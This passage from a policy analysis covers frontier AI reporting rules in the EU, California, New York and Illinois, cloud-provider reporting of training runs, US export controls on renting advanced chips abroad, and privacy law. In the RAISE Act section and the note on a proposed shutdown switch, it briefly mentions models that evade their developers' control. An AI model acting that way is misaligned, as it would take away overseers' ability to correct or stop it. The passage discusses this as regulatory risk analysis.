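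The safety questions concerned how developers protect their models and monitor them after release, and whether outsiders evaluate them. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents developers, notes that the documents were titled "Simple request for information". Mondaq explains that a company may ignore a "simple" request about an AI system, but under Article 91 the developer of a general-purpose model "shall supply" what the Commission asks for.

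The copyright requests are better evidence of how well self-reporting works. They went to companies that had not published the required summary of their training data and had not joined the AI Office's informal talks. Anyone can check whether a summary is on a company's website, yet at least twenty companies had none a year after the duty began. Some may have relied on the longer deadline for older models. Even so, a regulator would be unwise to assume that every developer will volunteer information that nobody else can check.

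The Commission seems to share that worry. According to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), which relays a report by the German technology site Heise, the Commission is building its own secure test environments so that it doesn't have to depend on developers' statements about their most advanced models.

### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026. Any frontier developer above the computing threshold must publish a transparency report when it releases a new model and report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Large frontier developers, which also exceed the revenue threshold, must publish a safety framework and regularly send the office a summary of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of their models. Center Forward (2026) notes that the law also protects employees who report dangers.

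New York's RAISE Act was originally quite different from California's SB 53. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it, and the final version of March 2026 uses California's thresholds, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*. Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* calls the scope of the two laws "largely identical". The RAISE Act defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than fifty people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, serious crimes committed without human oversight, or a model that evades its developer's or user's control.

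The main difference is how quickly a developer must report a critical incident after establishing that one has occurred: within 72 hours in New York and 15 days in California. If people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, New York requires the developer to warn the public safety authorities within 24 hours, according to Infobae's *Multas de hasta USD 3 millones y reportes en 72 horas* (2026).

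New York has also created the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), inside the state's financial regulator, to receive the incident reports and quarterly summaries of large developers' internal risk assessments. Large developers must register with DIGIT by 1 January 2027 and renew their statement at least every two years. Members of the public can also report suspected incidents. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* describes a new research centre at Binghamton University, with $55 million in funding, that will evaluate advanced models and help DIGIT review the companies' frameworks. Penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

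National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* explains that only some of the act's duties are limited to companies with more than $500 million in revenue, although some news reports say the whole act is. Fjordlys, with sales of $40 million, would not have to register, publish a framework or send quarterly summaries. But if it offered its model in New York, it would have to publish a basic transparency report by the day of release and report critical incidents.

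Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315 on 6 July 2026. It imposes duties similar to those in the other two laws and adds an independent audit of a developer's safety practices, which Dunne (2026) says no other American jurisdiction requires. He thinks the three laws were probably coordinated, with California supplying transparency, New York incident reporting and an oversight office, and Illinois the audit. The audit improves self-reporting because someone other than the developer examines whether its practices are sound. But it only helps with developers that have come forward, since auditors don't search for companies that should have reported and didn't.

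| Rule | Who reports | What | To whom | Deadline | When the duty begins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIS proposal, 2024 (never in force) | US developers and holders of large clusters | Training runs and clusters, then answers on security and tests | BIS | Quarterly; answers within 30 days | Up to six months before training |
| EU AI Act | Developers of models above the threshold for the EU market | Notice with computing estimate; serious incidents | European Commission | Notice within two weeks; incidents without undue delay | Before training, if the developer expects to cross the threshold |
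| California SB 53 | Frontier developers, with extra duties for large ones | Transparency reports and incidents; large developers add safety frameworks and internal-risk summaries | The public; Office of Emergency Services | Incidents within 15 days | Mainly at release |
| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | As in California | As in California, plus registration of large developers | The public; DIGIT | Incidents within 72 hours, or 24 in imminent danger; summaries quarterly | Mainly at release |
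| Illinois SB 315 (from January 2027) | As in California | Similar reports, plus independent audits for large developers | The public; state authorities | Set separately for each duty | Mainly at release |

The last column matters most for cloud training. None of the three states requires a developer to announce a training run, and New York's register will list companies but not their current projects. Officials will learn of a new model when customers do, unless a critical incident during training alerts them to the run or the summaries on internal use happen to reveal a model that a large developer is already using in-house.

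More states may follow the same pattern. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus around published safety frameworks and mentions bills in Michigan and Massachusetts. In New York, Hochul is considering an emergency switch to isolate or shut down an advanced model that is out of control, which would be an intervention and much stronger than a reporting requirement.

### The White House accord, Britain and China

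At the federal level, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (SpaceX's AI business) signed a voluntary "White House Accord on Super Intelligence" on 29 September 2026. According to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. The accord is not legally enforceable, and a company could fulfil all of its reported terms without telling the government that it was about to train a model.

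Britain has no law requiring developers to report frontier training. Its AI Security Institute tests models by agreement with the companies. The government's *Artificial intelligence update* of September 2026 listed no frontier AI bill, although a parliamentary committee called for a comprehensive one a week later. Since 2023, China has required companies that offer generative AI services capable of influencing public opinion to pass a security assessment and file details of their algorithms with the internet regulator. These requirements depend on what a service offers the public, so a company can train a large model for internal use without triggering them.

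### What cloud reports would add

The argument for adding cloud reports is that some developers may not report their own models. The European Commission can designate a model that nobody has notified, but only once it learns that the model exists. According to Mätzler, the AI Office has opened a complaint tool, a whistleblower tool and a reporting channel for companies that build on others' models. Each of them works only if somebody knows about the model and decides to report it. If a developer secretly trains a model on rented chips, the cloud provider may be the only outsider that knows anything about it, because it is collecting hundreds of millions of dollars in rent.

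A provider's records could also expose a wrong count. If a developer told the Commission that its model had stayed just under the threshold, the provider's chip counters would give an upper limit to check this against. But the Commission can't use Article 91 to request records from the cloud company that hosted the training, because requests under that article go to the model's developer.

For developers that do report, a second report from the cloud provider would add little. BIS expected no more than 15 companies to exceed its thresholds in 2024, all of them well-resourced technology firms, and officials hardly needed a report from Amazon to know that Anthropic trains large models. Anthropic rents from several companies, so one project could produce a notice from Anthropic and several from its providers, with each provider's notice covering only part of the work. The totals would rarely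 agree, because a provider counts failed runs and experiments that the developer may leave out. Officials would then spend time on discrepancies that have innocent explanations.

This objection is much stronger in Europe than in the United States. In Europe a cloud report would usually duplicate a notice that the developer must already give before training. No American law now requires such a notice, so a cloud report would be the government's only regular early information about a run. American legislators could get more, and more accurate, early information by reviving the developers' quarterly reports and using the cloud providers to check them.

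To check that developers have reported, a provider could ask any customer planning a very large run for the receipt of its notification, and contact the government only if the customer had none. This is similar to how Egan and Heim would have providers ask for proof of safety commitments. Honest developers would produce one extra document, and officials would receive a short list of cases worth following up. The provider would still have to recognise large training runs, which are difficult to measure.

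When a developer owns its machines, officials have no cloud provider to ask, so order 14110's other duty, to report the location and power of each large cluster, would be more useful. Chaudhry (2024), in *Request for Comment on BIS Rule for…*, made a similar proposal on behalf of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI. He wanted a registry of chips to track large collections of hardware, and a confidential channel for employees of AI companies. Officials could compare a list of clusters that could train a frontier model with the training runs that developers had announced, and ask the owner of any unmatched cluster what it was doing. The use might be harmless, such as serving customers, which is Anthropic's main use of Colossus 1.

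## Foreign companies that rent advanced chips

A Chinese developer generally can't have Nvidia's best chips shipped to China, but for several years it could apparently rent the same chips in Malaysia or Thailand without breaking American law. An interim final rule, which takes effect before the public comments on it, closed most of this gap on 19 November 2026. BIS, the US export control office, now requires a licence for large rentals of this kind. The customer's home country and the speed of the rented chips trigger the requirement, whether or not the customer's model is large or dangerous.

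### Why rental fell outside the export rules

The Export Administration Regulations cover goods, software and technology that leave the United States, and they still apply if a foreign buyer passes those goods on. BIS has used them since October 2022 to keep advanced AI chips out of China. But when a customer rents a chip in a data centre, the chip stays there and the customer receives only the results of its calculations. BIS advised that supplying computing capacity fell outside the regulations because, in wording quoted by WilmerHale, the provider is "not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user".

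In October 2023 BIS barred exporters from sending the chips to other countries "for an entity" with its headquarters in China or Macau. A Chinese company could no longer have them shipped to its own data centre in Malaysia. BIS did not specify whether a chip was also "for" a Chinese company if a Malaysian company bought it and rented it to that company. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), demand for chips then fell sharply in China and rose in nearby countries. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand were regularly among the ten largest importers of AI chips, though their economies ranked much lower.

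### Evidence of Chinese training abroad

The most prominent case is Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models. On 22 July 2026 Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House science office, said that Moonshot had trained its AI on a cluster of Nvidia GB300 chips in Thailand to get around export controls. *中国公司使用东南亚算力风险正在抬升*, an August 2026 article in the Chinese business magazine Caijing, reports the accusation and describes Moonshot's Kimi K3, a 2.8-trillion-parameter model, as close to the best closed American models in several evaluations.

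Kratsios also accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's leading model on a large scale. If he was right on both counts, it is hard to tell how much of Moonshot's success came from the rented chips and how much from Anthropic's outputs. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman replied that China opposes politicising technology and trade, without confirming or denying that the cluster existed. The article doesn't give the cluster's size, and the parameter count alone isn't enough to work out how much computation the training took.

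The practice seems to extend well beyond Moonshot. People in the data centre business told the magazine that many Chinese companies now train their models abroad and run them at home, where weaker chips are often good enough for inference. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated in October that remote access to foreign data centres would supply about 24 per cent of China's computing power by the end of 2026 and 31 per cent by the end of 2027. iG's *Como empresas de IA da China contornam sanções para obter chips* (2026) reports these figures and adds that three-quarters of the data centres were in Southeast Asia. The institute called this computing power difficult to measure, since neither the data centres nor their Chinese customers usually disclose who rents what.

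Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, is linked to orders for nearly $12 billion of Nvidia chips, according to Báo Mới's *Gần 12 tỷ USD đơn hàng chip Nvidia*, a Vietnamese summary of a Wall Street Journal investigation. American officials suspect that Megaspeed helped Chinese customers access restricted chips, but the company denies diverting any illegally. The Business Times' *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* reports that an Alibaba subsidiary financed a Malaysian company linked to Megaspeed.

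Data centre construction is consistent with these accounts. Customers had contracted for less than 400 megawatts of data centre capacity in the Malaysian state of Johor at the end of 2023, and for more than 2,300 by 2026. James Chai, a researcher at the ISEAS – Yusof Ishak Institute in Singapore, told the Journal that Chinese demand accounts for the enormous scale of the region's data centres. But neither orders nor buildings show what the customers do with the chips. Chinese internet companies also have users in Southeast Asia, and some of the capacity must serve them. There is good evidence that Chinese companies rent a great deal of computing power abroad, but the public evidence about particular training runs is mainly one official's accusation.

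### The Diffusion Rule and the May 2025 guidance

The Biden administration responded in January 2025, its last month in office, with the AI Diffusion Rule, formally the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*. The rule, issued by BIS, required a licence to export advanced chips to any country, with exceptions that depended on the destination. Eighteen close allies were in the most favoured tier, while many other countries had quotas. Large data centre operators could obtain a general authorisation if they accepted conditions on security and on where they placed their chips.

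Small orders needed no licence, up to a yearly limit per customer of 26.9 million in total processing performance (TPP), the BIS measure of chip power. This limit equalled roughly 1,700 H100 chips, which were common at the time. The rule also controlled the parameters of the most advanced closed models. According to National Law Review, this would have limited computing services for Chinese customers.

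In comments to BIS, the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA, 2025) objected that the rule was too broad because it imposed country quotas on mainstream computing products regardless of their use or the size of the cluster. This was a fair criticism of a measure aimed mainly at China. A university in a friendly country would need to know its country's tier and stay within the limit for small orders, even if it never rented chips to anyone.

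Companies had to comply by 15 May 2025, but that month the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it in the meantime. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* summarises the guidance that BIS issued in its place. Under the guidance, exporters supplying chips to a cloud provider that would use them to train models for Chinese companies should treat this as a red flag that the models might serve weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. A foreign company that trained such a model could end up on the Entity List, the US export blacklist.

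This was much narrower than a ban on rental. An exporter that investigated the red flag and found only a shopping chatbot could apparently go ahead. By August 2026 BIS investigators had reportedly started checking whether Chinese companies were getting computing power through third parties, but 财经 still said that renting in Southeast Asia was not in itself unlawful. Companies risked punishment if they were on a blacklist, hid their real owners from the provider or smuggled the chips into China.

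### The Remote Access Security Act

The Remote Access Security Act would amend the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the statute behind the regulations, to give BIS explicit power to control remote access to restricted technology, including rented chips, as it controls shipments. The House of Representatives passed the bill on 12 January 2026 by 369 votes to 22.

By mid-November the Senate had not yet acted on the bill. It lapses when the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027, unless the Senate passes it or supporters attach it to another bill, such as the yearly defence authorisation. BIS had urged Congress to pass the bill, which became awkward when BIS issued a similar control without it.

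Politics sped up the rule. In November Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned over his relationship with a former Megaspeed executive. The New York Times reported that American authorities had concluded she was a Chinese intelligence asset. China denied this, and Reuters could not verify it. According to The Business Times' sources, Chinese companies expected new restrictions and hurried to reserve Nvidia chips abroad. Within days, BIS announced the rule. In its announcement, BIS (2026) attributed the text to the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, which had directed BIS to issue it. WilmerHale reads this unusual statement as a sign that the government was divided.

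### The 12 million TPP limit

The rule applies to restricted-country companies, meaning those with headquarters or an ultimate parent company in Macau or in one of 22 countries under an American arms embargo. The 22 include China (with Hong Kong), Russia, Iran and North Korea. An exporter needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere abroad if it knows the data centre gives such companies access to more than 12 million in aggregate total processing performance (TPP).

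The TPP of one chip is its top speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works on. Nvidia's H100 reaches about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives roughly 15,800. On 8-bit numbers it is twice as fast, but each number is half as long, so the TPP stays the same. A customer therefore can't change its TPP by switching to less precise numbers. Aggregate TPP is the sum over all the chips in a group, and National Law Review calculated how many chips it takes to exceed the limit:

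| Chip | TPP of one chip | Chips needed to exceed 12 million |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |

A Chinese company that rents 757 H100s stays just below the limit. If each chip has a top speed of 10¹⁵ operations per second and runs at 40 per cent of it, the chips would together perform about 2.4 × 10²⁴ operations in 90 days. This is roughly a fortieth of the 10²⁶ at which the American state laws begin to apply. The same chips would take more than ten years to reach that threshold and just over a year to reach the European one of 10²⁵.

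BIS's rule restricts how much American computing power a rival country's companies can use, whether for frontier training or almost any other purpose. A limit a hundred times higher would still have covered a cluster like the one reported for GPT-6 Astra. The rule also applies to work other than training, so a Chinese company that rents a thousand H100s to answer its customers' questions exceeds the limit. This breadth fits BIS's stated aim of stopping companies from using data centres in third countries to get around the existing limits on shipments, which also don't depend on what a Chinese buyer wants to compute.

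The 757 chips could still perform 10²³ operations, the European Commission's indicative figure for a general-purpose model, in about four days. A Chinese company can therefore keep developing smaller models abroad without anyone applying for a licence.

### What a data centre has to count

Suppose Selat, an invented Malaysian company, has 10,000 H100s in Johor. It rents 2,000 of them to a company from Shenzhen and the rest to local banks and universities. This gives the Shenzhen company access to about 32 million TPP, well over the limit. An exporter that knows this needs a licence to send Selat additional advanced chips, even if they are for a university, because the requirement depends on what the data centre as a whole provides.

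Selat has duties of its own, although it has never exported anything. BIS treats a change to a restricted use as an "in-country transfer", which needs a licence even when the chips stay in the same racks under the same owner. If Selat had started with only local customers and later rented 2,000 chips to the Shenzhen company, it would have had to apply to BIS first. Exporters must warn buyers about this requirement when they sell the chips. Selat also can't avoid the requirement by building the chips into servers made mostly of foreign parts, because the usual exemption for small amounts of American content doesn't apply to restricted uses.

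Selat could reduce the Shenzhen company's share to 700 chips, or about 11 million TPP. If two other Chinese customers then rented 100 chips each, the three would have 14 million TPP between them. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) finds it unclear whether Selat would have to count the three customers' chips together. A cautious operator would count them together, because the limit refers to access by "companies" in the plural.

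Selat would also have to count chips at other sites if they are "linked data centers", which share resources, balance their workloads and copy data so that they work as a unit, even if the only connection is digital. Without this provision, an operator could stay below the limit by dividing a large cluster into buildings of 700 chips each. A customer could still rent from separate operators, but to perform 10²⁶ operations in 90 days it would need 43 of them, each just below the limit. If the customer connected all those chips for one training run, BIS might argue that it had linked the data centres. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) suggests that operators consider keeping the machines for restricted-country customers separate from the rest.

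Under the exception for commercial recommender systems, a data centre can give a Chinese online shop any amount of computing power to rank products for its customers, as long as the exporter files a report with BIS. But the system must be "exclusively designed and exclusively used" for ranking, filtering or suggesting. If the shop also used the rented chips to train a model that writes product descriptions, it would lose the exception.

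Data centres in the United States are outside the rule because their chips have never been exported. National Law Review concludes from the text that the rule doesn't cover computing rented from an American site. A Chinese company could therefore rent 100,000 chips in Texas without the licence that the rule requires for 800 chips in Johor. The unfinished 2024 proposal would at least have required a report on a large training run in the United States. The difference may make some sense, because American authorities can search a building in Texas or order its owner to disconnect a customer, but it leaves most American computing power outside a rule meant to restrict access to it.

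### Customers' customers and presumed knowledge

According to the preamble to the BIS rule, a licence is also needed when a data centre's customer is from an unrestricted country but trains models for a restricted-country company, takes part in such training or supplies models to one. The preamble refers to these as "super intelligence" models, using the administration's term for AI.

The rule could affect Fjordlys, the Norwegian software company, whose 120,000 GPUs amount to about 1.9 billion TPP, or 160 times the limit. If the GPUs were in Sweden, the rule would not apply when Fjordlys trained its model for the Norwegian market, but the data centre would need a licence if the model were for a bank in Shanghai. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer expects operators to change their contracts to require customers to reveal more about their own customers, which may be difficult to ask of a customer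 with no connection to China.

For this rule, BIS added a presumption to the export regulations' usual test of "knowledge". If a foreign data centre will not or cannot say whether anyone from a restricted country directly or indirectly owns or controls its customers, the exporter is presumed to know that the chips are for a restricted use, unless it resolves the doubt before shipping.

Under the Commerce Department's 2024 proposal, a provider could form a reasonable belief from documents that the customer supplied. The new rule counts missing documents against the exporter, so it is risky to sell to a data centre that keeps its customers' identities confidential, even if all those customers are Malaysian.

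The question of control also extends beyond the definition of a restricted-country company. A start-up headquartered in Singapore whose Chinese founder holds most of the votes has no Chinese parent company. But according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), BIS may be reading "ultimate parent" to include control as well as ownership. BIS wanted to stop Chinese companies from avoiding the rule by restructuring, and companies that really moved abroad may have trouble proving they did.

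### Existing rentals and the older control

A data centre that already provided a "significant volume" of computing power to restricted-country companies must obtain a licence, not just apply for one, by 17 February 2027, 90 days after the rule took effect. If it continues to provide that computing power without a licence after that date, it may face restrictions on future exports. BIS didn't define "significant volume", but A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) says it is reasonable to assume that anything above 12 million TPP counts.

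BIS will decide applications under the new control case by case, but it presumes that it will refuse most applications to ship advanced chips to China itself. The written policy therefore gives a Chinese company a better chance of renting a restricted chip than of buying one. BIS has published no decisions that would show whether the difference matters in practice.

A rental below the 12 million TPP limit may still violate an older control. BIS asserts in the preamble that the October 2023 control on chips "for an entity" already covered rentals in which a restricted-country company was the main remote user, with more than half of the data centre's computing power. If a small operator with 1,000 H100s rented 600 to a Chinese company, the rental would be below the new limit, at 9.5 million TPP, but above the old limit of half, at 60 per cent. According to BIS, the control "is not, and has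 never been" limited to shipments that go to the Chinese company itself. BIS told companies that had violated the control to report themselves.

### Five countries, the Emirates and monthly reports

BIS now requires a licence to send advanced chips to any buyer in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the buyer's customers are. BIS considers buyers there unusually likely to pass chips on to China. When it reviews an application, it weighs American security and how well the buyer's country enforces its own export controls and cooperates with BIS. Selat would need a supplier with a licence even if it stopped serving the Shenzhen company.

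Buyers with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States don't need this licence, so Amazon or Google can bring chips to Malaysia more easily than a Malaysian company can. But the exemption covers only the destination. An American company that rented more than 12 million TPP to Chinese customers from a site in Johor would need a licence to do so, like any other company.

In return for the exemption, exporters have to send BIS a report by the first business day of each month on the previous month's shipments. According to National Law Review, each report identifies:

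- the parties to the transaction and their ultimate parents
- the final destination and any additional end users
- the product, its export classification and its TPP
- the quantity and date

This regular reporting duty concerns AI computing hardware. BIS will learn from these reports how many chips an American cloud company has brought to Johor, but not whether a customer there has started a training run.

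Law firms disagree on whether the United Arab Emirates is a sixth country newly subject to a licence requirement. Holland & Knight lists it as one, with an exception for transactions that involve only pre-approved companies. Most other firms mention only the other five. The most likely explanation, from A&O Shearman, is that the requirement covers the Emirates only to the extent that a separate July 2026 rule provides. BIS also presumes that it will approve those applications, so an Emirati buyer has much less reason to worry than a Malaysian one.

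### How much security the rule buys

John Moolenaar, the chairman of the House Select Committee on the CCP, welcomed the rule as closing loopholes that China had exploited for years, in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026). The best evidence for his view is that Chinese companies rushed to reserve foreign chips in November, which they would have been unlikely to do if they could easily have managed without them. If the Institute for Progress is roughly right, the rule affects about a quarter of China's computing power, though an unknown part of that is in smaller rentals or used for recommender systems.

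Egan and Heim preferred monitoring foreign companies' chip rentals to banning them, since a provider can still cut off a renter. This argument is weaker for training than for inference. A customer that loses access to the chips can no longer run its model on them, but if it has already finished training, it still has the parameters. Monitoring training would help only if officials recognised a worrying run and stopped it within the weeks or months it lasted.

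The main doubt about a ban is that customers may turn to smuggled chips, which American officials cannot see or switch off. The Business Times' sources said that traders in China had already stockpiled restricted chips because they expected tougher rules. A Chinese university with close ties to the military bought Nvidia H200s in October despite being on the American blacklist, according to procurement records. But 100,000 chips for one data centre are much harder to smuggle than a few servers for a university. A ban therefore probably obstructs the largest training projects more than modest military research, which may need only a few hundred chips.

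The government's chip policy complicates the security argument. Since January 2026, under a rule in the Federal Register (2026), BIS has considered licences for shipments of some advanced chips to China. Shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of its shipments to American customers, and the Chinese recipient must prevent unauthorised remote access. These are not the most powerful chips, but anyone who thinks Chinese companies are too dangerous to rent computing power in Malaysia has to explain why they can buy some of that power for use in China.

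### Whether BIS had the authority

BIS can defend the new licence requirement as a control on chips, which the 2018 act clearly lets it regulate. Its regulations already define an in-country transfer as a change in an item's end use or end user within a foreign country, and BIS has long restricted exports for particular uses, such as missiles. In the rule's preamble, BIS called it "a logical extension of existing controls".

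The case against BIS's authority is that renting out a computer is a service, which BIS itself had advised was not an export. BIS had also asked Congress for new power over remote access. WilmerHale thinks it is unclear whether BIS has statutory authority for every part of the rule. A court might accept that BIS can attach conditions to a chip when it allows the export, but doubt that it can impose new conditions on a Malaysian company that lawfully bought its chips in 2024. However, the 2018 act exempts most export control decisions from the usual procedure for challenging federal rules, so a court might never decide the question.

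BIS's claim about the past is harder to defend. If rentals to a Chinese main user had needed a licence since 2023, BIS had little reason to tell exporters in May 2025 that training for Chinese companies was only a red flag. Morrison Foerster calls such claims "contestable", and National Law Review mocks the idea of a surprise prohibition that had supposedly existed all along. A data centre that followed the earlier advice now has to decide whether to report itself for conduct that BIS had seemed to permit. It would have a good argument that it lacked fair notice, but few companies that depend on Nvidia's chips will want to make that argument against the office that licenses those chips.

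### Lost business and other countries' laws

Soon after the rule took effect, Nvidia told partners in Southeast Asia that it was temporarily suspending shipments, according to Yicai Global's *SE Asian Data Center Boom to Likely Cool as Nvidia Tightens Supply* (2026). A suspension also hurts operators that have no Chinese customers.

Nobody knows how much business American companies will lose. Nvidia reported $12.4 billion of revenue from China in the six months to 26 July 2026, 7 per cent of its total, but this excludes chips that it sold elsewhere and Chinese companies then rented. Culper Research estimated that more than 20 per cent of Nvidia's revenue in the previous financial year was connected with China. Culper is a short seller, which profits when a share price falls, so it had a reason to make Nvidia's dependence look large. Nvidia can sell many of the affected chips to someone else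 as long as demand exceeds supply, but the operators in Johor can't move their buildings.

American cloud companies lose Chinese customers at their foreign sites but gain an advantage over local competitors in the five newly licensed countries. Customers elsewhere may see little change except longer forms. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) stresses that the rule doesn't ban American chips in allied countries, so it avoids much of what the chip industry disliked about the Diffusion Rule.

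The American rule also governs what a Malaysian company may do in Malaysia with machines it owns, for a customer that Malaysian law allows it to serve. The United States has long claimed this kind of authority over exported goods, and a buyer accepts it as a condition of getting the chips. But The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department will also watch for countries that tolerate evasion and may respond with import restrictions or blacklisting. The United States could then punish a country's exporters simply because their government declined to enforce American policy.

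Malaysia has so far responded with its own controls. Shortly before the rule appeared, its trade minister said that data centres would have to disclose their GPU imports and power use. These disclosures may help Malaysia show that it isn't a transit point for smugglers, and they give its government information that it would otherwise have to get from Washington. Malaysia has a lot to protect, because it expects the data centres to bring many jobs, up to 90 per cent of them for local workers.

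### Chinese chips as a substitute

The evidence so far is against opponents' frequent argument that export controls create a market for Chinese chips. iG reports that Chinese chips still lag behind, and Chinese companies have rented Nvidia's chips abroad and bought them on the black market at some legal risk, which they wouldn't do if Huawei's were nearly as good. BIS has also made it harder to switch to Chinese chips. It warned in May 2025 that anyone using Huawei's Ascend chips risked violating American rules, and the November rule makes it harder for Chinese companies to design their own chips and have them made in foreign factories.

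The argument is stronger over a longer period, because Chinese developers who can't rent Nvidia's chips would have to use Chinese ones, and the income can help Chinese chipmakers develop better chips. Something similar has happened with models, although for different reasons. The Wire China's *Surrounding American AI from the South* (2026) reports that the American share of model downloads from platforms such as Hugging Face fell from 60 to 16 per cent in four years as cheap Chinese alternatives appeared. An Indonesian researcher told the magazine that local developers consider Anthropic's Claude better but "will always pick the cheapest one".

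Chips are harder to replace than models. A developer can download another model in an afternoon, but an operator that changes chips has to replace its servers and adapt its customers' software. An operator planning a new data center in Johor, however, has no servers to replace and may ask Huawei for a quote if Nvidia can't give it a delivery date.

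## Privacy, confidentiality, speech and the burden of reporting

Renting 120,000 GPUs is lawful, but the Commerce Department's 2024 proposal would require Fjordlys's American provider to give the government the customer's payment details, its founders' names and the dates of its training run. By the time the comment period closed in April 2024, civil liberties groups and trade associations had objected on grounds of privacy, free speech and cost. The proposal also raises legal questions about trade secrets and the treatment of foreigners.

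The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT, 2024), a civil liberties group, supported the aim of keeping foreign hackers off American servers but argued that the training reports would make providers break a federal privacy statute. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition (i2Coalition, 2024), whose members include cloud providers and web hosts, asked the Department of Commerce to withdraw the proposal. CCIA (2024), a technology trade association, had "serious concerns about the effectiveness" of the identity checks and signed a joint letter with other industry groups. NetChoice (2024), another trade association, feared that parts of the proposal could stifle AI innovation. In its *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024), the think tank ITIF agreed with the goal but expected the measures to be ineffective.

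Most of the objections apply much more strongly to the proposal's identity checks, which cover every foreign account, than to its reports on a few very large training runs.

### Privacy in records that a provider holds

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches. Police usually need a warrant to search for evidence of a crime, and a judge must find probable cause before issuing one. But collecting information is generally a search only if it intrudes on someone's property or on a reasonable expectation of privacy. A customer that objects to a report must therefore show that it could reasonably expect privacy in records held by its cloud provider.

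The main obstacle is the Supreme Court's *United States v. Miller* (1976). Federal agents who suspected Mitch Miller of running an untaxed whiskey distillery subpoenaed his records from two banks, which complied without telling him. The Court held that he had no Fourth Amendment interest in the records because they belonged to the banks and contained information he had voluntarily given the banks. Lawyers call this the third-party doctrine.

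In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court refused to apply the third-party doctrine to a week of records showing which phone masts a suspect's phone had connected to. The Court went further in *Chatrie v. United States*, decided on 29 June 2026. Police investigating a robbery in Virginia had obtained Google's location data for every phone within 150 metres of a credit union, and later two hours of data on a shorter list of phones. Google's service recorded a phone's position about every two minutes, to within 20 metres. The Court held that obtaining even two hours of this data was a search, and left a lower court to decide whether the warrant was adequate.

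Justice Kagan's majority opinion rests on two differences between location data and bank records. Location data reveals far more about a person's life, and phone users don't really choose to share it, because they generate it by doing ordinary things with a device that is close to a necessity. Neither difference applies to Fjordlys's invoice. A list of chip-hours reveals nothing about anyone's family, health or religion, and a company that signs a $259 million contract knows that its supplier will keep records. Names, payments and computing totals probably still fall under *Miller*.

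A customer's code, training data and model parameters are different. The Court compared location data to emails and documents that a user stores on Google's servers but reasonably regards as his own. An unreleased model on a provider's machines fits that description well, so an official would probably need a warrant to get a copy from the provider.

Power and network readings fall somewhere between an invoice and a stored model in how private they are. The provider collects them for its own purposes, as a bank keeps its ledgers. But *Chatrie* also relies on a 2001 case in which pointing a police thermal imager at a house counted as a search, even though the device detected only heat. A rented server has much less protection than a home, so providers can probably report routine readings without a warrant. The argument for requiring one is stronger if officials use the readings to infer what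 kind of model a customer is building.

*Chatrie* has made these predictions less certain. Justice Gorsuch, who agreed with the result but not the reasoning, asked whether the majority meant to give the third-party doctrine "a quiet burial" for anything people share through smartphone apps. Lower courts had still been applying the doctrine broadly. Fallon, a lawyer at Robinson+Cole, cites a Pennsylvania ruling that people generally have no reasonable expectation of privacy in their unprotected Google searches.

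### Standing reports and inspections on demand

*Miller* concerned subpoenas about one suspect, and the Court noted that the case involved no blanket reporting requirement. A closer precedent for cloud reports is *California Bankers Association v. Shultz* (1974), a challenge to the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970. According to law.co's summary, the Treasury's rules required banks to keep copies of cheques over $100 and report domestic cash transactions above $10,000. The act also required reports on certain foreign dealings. The Supreme Court upheld both reporting requirements. It considered the domestic rules reasonable and said the foreign ones singled out large transactions with the greatest potential for avoiding federal law.

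A duty to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations has the same structure, except that the threshold is in operations instead of dollars. The main difference is that the banks reported completed payments, while a cloud provider would report a customer's plans. *California Bankers* doesn't settle how much a government may ask about plans. In a separate opinion, Justice Powell warned against wide-ranging inquiries that touch unnecessarily on people's intimate affairs. A question about chip types is far from that, but a demand for a developer's internal research discussions might come closer.

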